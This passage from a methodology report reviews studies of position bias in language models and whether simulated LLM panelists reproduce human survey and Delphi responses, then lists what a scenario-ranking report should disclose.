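
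#### The models' own position bias

Language models also have order effects, which are small when a question has a clear answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of four positions in thousands of exam questions. The gap between the best and worst positions, averaged over four prompting methods, was 20.7 points for the smallest model and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering had almost no bias.

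Ranking futures is a different task, because nobody can look up the right answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment with four models in which position bias was detectable only when a model got roughly 60 to 95 per cent of questions right, so bias may be hard to see on questions a model finds easy. On matters of judgement, the results are mixed. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models compare two people trying to persuade someone, and 12 of the models chose the person listed first 45 to 58 per cent of the time, close to even. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), 12 models judged which of two texts was better, and on average they kept their verdict in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons when the texts were swapped. The preference for the first text was strongest in two small models.

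In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers shifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew, so order is more likely to affect a ranking of 24 risks than one of three scenarios. If simulated panelists can see one another's choices, a slight preference may also grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models, but warns that even a little could lead a whole group to settle on whichever option was at the top early on.

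#### Whether simulated panels respond like people

Even a model without position bias could predict people's answers poorly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, play 640 Koreans with detailed life stories and answer questions from national surveys. Its answers missed the real results by 31 percentage points on average when the options were in their original order, and by 33 when the researchers shuffled them. An organiser who looked only at that two-point difference would have called the panel robust, although it was badly wrong in both orders.

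The simulated Koreans were also too similar to one another. Two of them with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people. An organiser who used such answers to plan a survey would expect far too much agreement and recruit too few people.

Simulated panels would also be a poor way to rehearse the rounds of a Delphi study, in which feedback from other panelists is supposed to cause the changes of opinion. When Jang and colleagues let simulated citizens debate, many changed their minds, but in five of six models the groups ended up in nearly the same place even when members could not see what the others had said.

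Simulated order effects can also differ from human ones. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment about judging men and women in various professions. The order of presentation had no significant effect on people but a large one on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models. In a small trial for *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), reversing the answer options changed one model's simulated loneliness gap between age groups from 0.50 to −1.67, making the other group appear lonelier.

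*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. A simulated panel may therefore help an organiser guess which of several wordings is worth testing on people. It can also expose unclear instructions and errors in the analysis program before any expert takes the survey. The organiser should vary the order for simulated panelists too, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did by reversing the response scale for half of its samples. But the organiser still has to test people to measure the size of an order effect among them.

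### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know how the panel saw the scenarios. A report should include:

- the exact question, with the full text and name of every scenario
- every order that panelists saw, how the organiser assigned the orders, and how many people started and finished each version
- the results for each order separately, as well as the combined ranking
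- the answer format and the rule for combining answers, whether the organiser chose the rule in advance, and the ranking under at least one other rule
- a measure of agreement, and an interval for each scenario's rank
- any check for careless answers, and the results before and after correction
- the smallest order effect that the panel could reliably have detected
- the model, instructions and number of runs for any simulated panelists, with their answers kept apart from those of people

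If all panelists saw the scenarios in the same order, the report should say so and describe the ranking as untested for order effects. Publishing the anonymized individual rankings lets others try different rules and tests.

Separate results for each order are the most useful item on the list. In the reversed-list example, readers who saw only the combined figures would conclude that slow progress won. With the results for each order, they could work out that moderate progress was ahead.
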